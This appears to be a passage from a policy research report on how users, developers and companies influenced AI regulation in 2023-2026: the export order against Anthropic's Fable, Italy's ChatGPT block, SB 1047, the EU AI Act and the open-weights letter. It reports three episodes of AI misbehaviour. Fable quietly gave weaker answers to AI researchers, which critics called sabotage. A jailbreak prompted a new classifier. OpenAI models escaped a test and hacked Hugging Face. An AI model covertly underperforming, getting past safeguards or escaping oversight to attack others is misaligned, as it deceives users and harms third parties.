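Anthropic informed its users but doesn't seem to have mobilized them. In its statement of 12 June, the company apologized for the disruption, called the order a misunderstanding and set out its case. It did not ask readers to sign anything or contact anyone. When Axios asked about Stamos's letter, Anthropic pointed to the same statement. Asked about Legion's lawsuit, it pointed to another, in which it said it was "grateful to the administration". Anthropic may have appealed to users by email or in the app, but reporters would probably have noticed a message to so many people.

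Anthropic did look for support among experts, and gave Moussouris the Amazon report to read. This seems to have annoyed the administration. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) lists two things that made the dispute worse after the shutdown: a blog post in which Anthropic dismissed Amazon's findings, and its use of a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". If one expert could irritate officials that much, mass calls from users like TikTok's would probably have made the talks harder.

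### Why the government lifted the order

Negotiation and new safeguards are the best-supported explanation for why the controls were lifted. Talks on 15 June, the day after the experts' letter, ended with the controls still in place, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

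Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that something about them had changed.

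Both sides had reasons to describe it this way, since the government could lift the order without admitting a mistake and Anthropic could show that it was cooperative. Anthropic still maintained that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous, and said that some of its commitments continued work it was already doing. The new classifier may therefore have done less to improve security than to give officials a reason to back down.

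Direct lobbying also seems to have helped, by repairing personal relations. Tom Brown of Anthropic was "instrumental" in repairing them through several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Expert opinion may have contributed. The letter's signatories made the same technical argument Anthropic was making in the talks, and they had less to gain from it. But officials did not say the letter had persuaded them, and they did not adopt the open process the signatories had asked for.

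Lawyers had good reasons to doubt that the order was legal. American export rules cover releasing controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the model's code or parameters, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was releasing the technology. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of what a model does by training their own models on its answers. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

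Legion's lawsuit raised some of these doubts a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls, and no court ruled on the question. Officials might have lifted the order to avoid defending it in court, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The order angered foreign governments. French President Emmanuel Macron told other leaders at the G7 summit that the limits were a "bad thing" and partly "strictly nationalist", according to Grenada Chronicle. Politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for Europe to depend less on American AI (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer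 relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

All this made the order harder to keep in place, but no official has publicly given it as the reason for the reversal. American organizations also got access back first, while allied governments and foreign companies had to wait, which is some evidence against that explanation.

User pressure is the least supported explanation. The one petition was very small, and neither Lutnick's announcement nor Kessler's testimony credited users with anything. The government could have feared a future backlash, which is how platform power is supposed to work, but that would be hard to reconcile with how quickly it issued the order.

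It isn't clear that the government lost. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the administration's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. On that view, the shutdown had achieved its purpose by the time it ended.

### What users won from Anthropic

Users had more success when they complained about Anthropic itself. The 319-page document released with Fable disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to people working on cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that within hours, AI researchers and developers were accusing the company of sabotage. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Some safety experts who usually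 side with Anthropic also objected.

Anthropic apologized the day after the release and promised to make the limits visible. Fable would notify users when it flagged a request and pass the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users can probe visible ones, so those take longer to get right. It kept the restriction. The programmer Simon Willison, whose post quotes the explanation, argued that Anthropic should have dropped it (Willison, 2026).

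These critics won a partial change in about a day without a mass campaign. Many of them were well known in the field, and Anthropic could make the change without anyone's permission. Customers who disliked the price were less successful. When Fable came back, subscribers on most plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reported that this gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. Android Authority reported that an Anthropic engineer had suggested Fable would return to the standard plans when capacity allowed.

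The settlement with the government also made the product slightly worse. It tightened the limits on hacking, which some users had wanted loosened. Many users had complained from the start that Fable's safeguards blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would do so more often during routine coding. People who tell pollsters they want AI regulated may still resent a safeguard that interrupts their work.

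### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day and offered refunds to subscribers.

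Italians mostly worked around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that searches for tools to bypass online restrictions rose, as did use of the Tor network, which hides a user's location. They also estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, which suggests that people found substitutes or ways to regain access. Fable's users could also turn to substitutes, but they could not regain access because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

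Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate, so at least one elected politician saw some advantage in siding with users. But the Garante is independent of the government, so it did not have to listen to him. Culpepper and Thelen expect this kind of regulator to be the hardest for a platform's users to influence.

OpenAI did not try to rally its users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government, though it believed it was following the law. In mid-April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after four weeks. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It also had to plan a stronger age check and pay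 for a public information campaign.

Anthropic likewise got its model back by negotiating and changing the product. But Italy's conditions were public more than two weeks before ChatGPT returned, so users and critics could judge whether they were reasonable. In the American case, the public learned the terms only after the government had accepted them.

### How far the two cases apply to safety laws

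Both cases involved orders from officials to a single company rather than votes on a safety law. A bill usually takes months to pass, and users can write to the legislators who will vote on it. Lutnick's order took effect the evening it arrived, and the later decisions were made in private talks, so a user who wanted to help would have had trouble knowing whom to call.

An order against one company also leaves its rivals' products available, so users have less reason to protest than they would against a law that made every assistant worse. But both orders removed a product, while laws such as SB 53 leave products available. Few people campaigned for Fable even when it disappeared, so a developer would probably find it harder to get them to campaign against a reporting deadline.

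A longer ban on an older product could go differently. Fable was three days old and ChatGPT had been public for four months, and both companies began negotiating their products' return almost immediately. Neither government tried to withhold an assistant for a year from people who had organized their work around it.

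## Can open-source developers stop or rewrite a safety law?

Few consumers campaigned for Fable, and those who did could add little to what Anthropic had already told officials. Software developers are a smaller group but have had more success with legislators. They won an exemption from the European copyright directive when most of its other opponents lost.

### An exemption for shared code

The European Commission wrote Article 13 with services like YouTube in mind, but the draft could also have covered the code-sharing site GitHub, because computer code is under copyright too. Programmers often reuse one another's work under licences that allow it, so a filter that looked for copied passages would probably have blocked a good deal of legal code.

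In 2017 two advocacy groups, the Free Software Foundation Europe and OpenForum Europe, began a campaign called Save Code Share against the draft EU copyright directive. GitHub also opposed the draft and in 2018 asked its users to contact members of the European Parliament. The final directive exempts open-source platforms even if they are run for profit, while online encyclopedias must be non-profit to be exempt. This was useful to GitHub because Microsoft had bought it in 2018.

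No one has measured how much the developers' messages contributed, but the developers were asking for much less than the people who marched in Munich. The record companies behind Article 13 wanted more money from YouTube and lost nothing when legislators exempted code-hosting sites. It is harder for developers to win an exemption from a safety law, because its supporters worry about the release of very capable open-weight models, among other things.

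### What developers have that consumers lack

Developers can explain to a legislator what a clause would do to their software, which few chatbot users could. They also have a direct legal stake because they might be sued over a model they publish, while frontier safety laws put no duties on people who merely use one.

The open-source community was also organized before any AI bill appeared. It has foundations such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people downloading models could easily see an appeal.

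Open-source developers do not make up a large group of voters. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, cites a joint statement in favour of openness with over 1,200 signatories. By contrast, Uber's petition produced 17,000 emails in one city. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of voters, because one developer can download a model many times and many downloaders live abroad.

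Open-source developers depend on large companies for money and models. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Hugging Face raised money in 2023 from investors including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. Many start-ups build on models that Meta gives away. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), their ultimate fear was that a new law would lead Meta to stop doing so. A small developer can sincerely oppose a bill because it would burden Meta, which makes it hard for a legislator to tell whose interests the developer represents.

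### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of open-source developers' influence on a frontier safety law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. No public model was that large at the time.

Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could sue developers that broke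 these rules.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* notes that large technology companies said little about the employee protections, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers.

### Liability for other people's changes

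Open-weight developers objected mainly to being responsible for what strangers might do with their models. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. This can teach the model medical vocabulary, but it can also remove the model's safeguards.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that an early draft of the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and every version derived from it. Nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. The draft also treated a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The coalition thought this test nearly impossible to pass, because fine-tuning can add almost any capability.

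Supporters had a good answer to the complaint about modifications. They argued that a developer that can't recall a model or stop people from removing its safeguards has more reason to find out, before release, what people could turn the model into. So the two sides agreed on the technical facts but disagreed about who should bear the risk.

Wiener largely conceded the point about shutdowns. In Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, the senator said the requirement was never meant to cover copies outside a developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this explicit. But the amendment did not exempt open-weight developers from testing, or from the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill would have left nearly all open models alone, though it might have stopped a company from publishing the weights of a very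 capable one.

### The campaign against the bill

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. It is unclear how many people sent the letter. In the firm's podcast episode *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha said that the legal risks would leave American open-source research "completely crushed".

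More than 130 founders signed a letter organized by Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. They claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was misleading, because the bill required developers to certify certain facts about their models under penalty of perjury, and perjury means knowingly lying. In reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that he was "generally correct" about that.

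Chris Lengerich, the founder of a group called Context Fund, made the better argument behind the claim. He told Bloomberg Law that people normally swear to things that have already happened, whereas under the bill they would be swearing to what a model might do. An honest developer might worry about how a jury would judge such a forecast ten years later.

Andreessen Horowitz made other claims that don't match the bill's text. It told Wiener that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's thresholds. But that threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and none of the three was a fine-tuned version of such a model. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely objects to the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty.

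Both investors presented themselves as defenders of small companies. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones, but according to Transformer, both investors also owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the few companies the bill was written to regulate.

People who worked on open models were often more moderate than the investors. In Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with positions the company had already taken. Jernite objected that the bill treated public bodies and research groups that train large models as if they were companies. The AI Alliance opposed the bill but listed the changes it wanted if the basic design stayed.

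Academics gave the opposition much of its authority. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work helped start the current era of AI, called the bill "troubling" and later argued in *Fortune* that it would badly hurt open-source development. The article did not mention that Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill did not pass, but Chinese models still took the lead, and in October 2026 they were the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage.

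### The campaign for the bill

The bill had prominent academics on its side too. More than 70 endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Over 120 employees of frontier developers also endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company the bill might have covered. One of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, received money from Open Philanthropy, a wealthy foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks.

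The bill's supporters used the same methods as its opponents. By the sponsors' count, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September 2024, and over 7,000 signed a petition from the advocacy group Accountable Tech. These numbers are modest for a state of 39 million people.

Wiener answered the main objections to the bill. The bill left out start-ups unless they spent $100 million training a model. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, while under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue over a failure to take precautions. He argued that a company could not avoid the law by leaving California, because the law covered anyone who did business there. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text contained no such provision.

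The polls mostly favoured the bill's supporters. After the Center for AI Safety and the California Chamber of Commerce published rival polls, people from both camps agreed on a neutral wording. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it under that wording. Tech workers also favoured the bill, which undercuts anyone who claimed to speak for them in opposing it, though most tech workers don't develop open-weight models.

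### What the critics changed

Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily in June and August.

| Subject | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs |
| Shutdown | The model and all its derivatives | Only copies the developer controls |
| Modified models | The original developer is responsible | Anyone who spends over $10 million on fine-tuning takes over responsibility |
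| Standard for safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Criminal perjury | Civil penalties |
| Oversight | A new state division | A board with a seat for the open-source community |

Open-source developers asked directly for the changes to the rules on shutdowns and modified models, and they can claim much of the credit for them. Wiener held a town hall with developers at GitHub's offices and thanked the community for criticism that had led to amendments. But he did not grant the general open-source exceptions the AI Alliance wanted.

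Anthropic probably influenced the August amendments more than open-source developers did. The company had offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the new state division and made other changes. After he made many of them, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most open-source critics and their investors still opposed the bill.

The Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May. At the end of August, the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it again, 29 to 9. Opposition had grown over the summer, but the form letters had not come close to defeating the bill. The legislature was unlikely to override a veto, because the Assembly majority was five votes short of the required two-thirds and California's lawmakers had not overridden a governor since 1979.

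### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using the model for something risky, but he did not mention open source.

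Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models is odd, because hardly anyone had asked him to include them, and open-source developers and start-ups had spent months trying to keep them out. Astral Codex Ten took this as a sign that he was hiding his real reasons for the veto.

The complaint about risky uses is easier to trace. The AI Alliance, many start-up founders and the computer scientist Andrew Ng had all recommended regulating how people use models instead of how developers build them. Newsom had clearly heard the developers' arguments. Less than two weeks before the veto, he told an audience at a Salesforce conference that he was worried about a "chilling effect", particularly in the open-source community.

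Open-source developers may not have decided the outcome. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had more lobbyists, had made similar arguments. Newsom had also been warning against overregulation since May, before Y Combinator's letter or the form letters, so he may have needed little persuading.

Members of Congress probably made a veto politically easier for Newsom. In August, eight House Democrats from California urged him to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, came out against it. Newsom could hardly ignore so many members of his own party. The bill's supporters argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that the House members had misdescribed it, including its effect on open source. The House members and Pelosi cited Li, so the academics may have influenced Newsom through Congress as well as directly.

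Supporters of the bill also suspect that Newsom's donors influenced him. Astral Codex Ten names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Its account relies on anonymous supporters and includes no direct evidence that Conway changed the governor's mind.

Newsom most likely vetoed the bill because he was already sceptical and because large companies, investors and fellow Democrats made a veto politically easy. Open-source developers gave all of them, including Newsom, a more appealing argument than the cost to Google. The developers might not have stopped the bill without these allies, since they had failed to stop it in the legislature. There is little sign that mass messages from either side mattered.

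Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's political arm called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release. The same day, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise on new rules. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

### Where Europe's exemptions stop

European legislators wrote open-source exemptions into the AI Act. One covers AI systems, meaning finished software built on models, released under a free and open-source licence. It doesn't apply to systems that are used for high-risk purposes such as hiring, that involve practices the law bans, or that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

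A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. A provider that publishes a model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other providers keep for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

A model loses its exemption once the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to it, normally at 10^25 training operations, even if its provider gives the weights away. This limit is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was above the European limit but below the Californian one.

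The Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) mentions. A company loses the exemption if it charges for the model or restricts who may use it. Meta's Llama models would not qualify, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The guidelines also address responsibility for modified models, the issue that had divided California. Someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and is then responsible only for the modification.

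In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, and others had asked for this kind of protection in a joint paper on how the law could support open source. They wanted lighter duties for collaborative projects and a clear statement that sharing software components does not by itself make someone a provider.

The French start-up Mistral, whose early models were open-weight, had more powerful help. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European companies like Mistral. In February 2024, before the European Parliament gave the law final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose weights it did not publish. Some members complained that they had been defending an American company's partner in the name of European open source.

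The AI Act's exemption for open-source models resembles the copyright directive's exemption for GitHub. In both cases, developers persuaded legislators to remove burdens that did little to serve the law's purpose. They did not win an exemption for the most capable models, which would have required the AI Act's supporters to give up most of what they wanted.

### The open-weights letter of 2026

In July 2026 the threat in Washington was a ban on Chinese models rather than a safety law. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower price. Some officials wanted to stop American companies from using such models. Their reasons included cybersecurity and the fear that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable through distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

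In 2025 officials had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who feared holding back innovation blocked all these plans, and that officials returned to the idea because of Kimi. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among others, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

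On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admitted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argued against banning open weights. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) points out that they did not mention China or Moonshot.

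The letter began with 25 signatories. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026) counted 235 in *Open letters about AI development*, posted on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270.

Google and OpenAI did not sign immediately, but did so over the first weekend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) does not explain the delay. Both companies earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, which cheap open ones could undercut. But they may also have disliked officials deciding which models Americans can use. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before it released a model in June, shortly after the order against Fable.

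### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, and others responded by accusing it of using safety to protect its business. An anonymous source close to the administration had already told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies proposed banning open-source models.

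Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about terrorists or foreign armies but would shield companies like his from competition. Anthropic instead supported keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

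Amodei agreed with the letter's points on competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well.

This argument against the letter is stronger than the accusation about Anthropic's motives. The signatories based their case for openness mainly on software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. They offered no similar case for biology. Amodei did not show that current open models are dangerous in this way either, and said that testing should settle the question.

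Mandatory tests could still hurt open-weight developers more than Anthropic. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter and try again. An open-weight developer can also add one, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter, so a regulator might refuse to allow the release. Anthropic can therefore oppose a ban and still support a rule that would keep some open models off the market. Open-weight developers had the same disagreement with Wiener.

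### What the government did next

The signatories have so far got most of what they wanted, though it is unclear how much the letter helped. The administration had started defending open models before the letter appeared. That week Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation and condemned only large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 23 July British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind other frontier models at hacking, which made an emergency ban harder to justify.

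In early August the White House completed a framework under which developers voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that these open models would be exempt. The framework states that it does not restrict open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which adds that the fate of Chinese models was "far from resolved". Officials stopped short of promoting open models. Later that month they left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

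By November some officials wanted to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that "could anger industry or Beijing". This is the best sign that companies' objections carried weight, although the officials worried about China's reaction too. Two House committee chairs had also begun investigating American companies that use Chinese models, and had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

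The industry is still lobbying. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Companies or a community?

The letter is much better evidence of what companies think than of what developers think. Every signatory was an organization. Some clearly belong to the open-source community, including the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which signed later. But most were businesses, and the first 25 signatories also included three investment firms or start-up funders.

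Many of the first 25 signatories had financial ties to one another. Andreessen Horowitz signed, and so did at least four companies it had invested in: Mistral, Replit, Black Forest Labs and Arena. Another signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped launch. Nvidia had invested in Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection and Hugging Face. These ties don't make the signatures fake, but they do mean that the 25 opinions were not all independent.

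Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts the signatories' high-minded language and looks at what each stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and would gain new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic began making their own. Replit sells tools built on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models are cheap. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said openly that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices.

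Replit also has an interest as a user of open-weight models. Many of the signatories build products on these models and would have lost something if the government had banned Chinese ones. They did not need Nvidia to tell them this. Unlike Uber's riders, they have their own lawyers and lobbyists, and they signed as companies rather than as constituents. Uber itself signed, but there is no evidence that it asked its riders to do anything.

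A letter that individual developers could sign would have been a better test of the community's opinion. Four days after the companies' letter, employees of frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison says 1,324 people signed. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. The signers work mostly for closed laboratories and were writing about a different problem, so they don't represent open-source developers either. But their employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose names were on the companies' letter, and readers could not have learned from that letter how worried many of the staff were.

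## Do frontier developers rally their users, and do they need to?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights spoke for themselves, and frontier developers have mostly done the same on safety laws. There seems to be no recorded case of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI asking its users, in a product or by email, to support or oppose an AI safety rule. The record is thin, particularly for the companies other than OpenAI. An appeal to every ChatGPT user would have made the news within hours, as TikTok's appeal to its users did, but reporters might never hear about an email to a few thousand business customers.

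### The closest thing to an appeal

OpenAI endorsed bills in its policy newsletter for the first time in the May 2026 issue, *Intelligence as a Utility*. It backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, and SB 315, the Illinois bill on frontier models. The newsletter explained both bills but did not ask readers to contact anyone.

OpenAI could reach far more people than its newsletter does. More than 9 million Californians, nearly a quarter of the state's population, used ChatGPT every week in August 2025. A quarter of these users were aged 18 to 24 and a third were 25 to 34, according to the letter published by the California State Senate (2025). OpenAI also runs a training programme, the OpenAI Academy, whose online lessons had reached about 3.5 million people by May 2026. Comcast asked the beneficiaries of its philanthropy for political help, but nothing suggests that OpenAI has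 asked the Academy's members.

A likely explanation for frontier developers' silence is that they have had little to ask for that users would want. Most frontier safety laws don't change the product, and most frequent users tell pollsters they want more regulation. Developers have also had other ways to influence the laws, and OpenAI has changed its position on several of those laws. Inexperience doesn't explain the silence, since Google put a petition against SOPA on its home page and its subsidiary YouTube campaigned against Article 13.

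### What OpenAI has asked for

| Date | OpenAI's request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Reject California's SB 1047 and leave the subject to Congress | Newsom vetoed it |
| August 2025 | Let developers satisfy California's rules by meeting federal or European ones | Newsom signed SB 53 the next month |
| April 2026 | Pass Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit liability | No sign that it passed |
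| May 2026 | Pass Illinois's SB 315 | Became law in July |
| August 2026 | Extend SB 53 to models still in training | No sign of an amendment so far |
| September 2026 | Enact four more California bills and mandatory national rules | The four bills became law; Congress has not passed national rules |

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained that in its letter the company did not criticize "a single provision of the bill" and argued only that Congress should handle the matter, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. In 2025, when some Republicans in Congress wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company supported the goal of a strong national approach. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) calls the company's later interest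 in shaping state laws an abrupt departure from that position.

The Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, was the hardest of OpenAI's requests to defend. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, caused at least $1 billion in property damage, or involved using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer would not have been liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the bill focused on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

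Two law professors criticized the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its liability typically doesn't depend on its state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a weak requirement. The bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans it required. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for some harms to children.

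The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* lists a referral to a panel on AI and social media on 18 February, and the bill does not seem to have advanced further. In May the legislature passed SB 315 instead, almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side, both supporting SB 315, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*.

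### Why OpenAI changed its mind

In late July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed a narrow definition of the incidents to be covered, limited to conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped from a test without threatening anyone else's confidential information would seem to fall outside that definition.

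On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. The national rules would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable models. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what its models could do.

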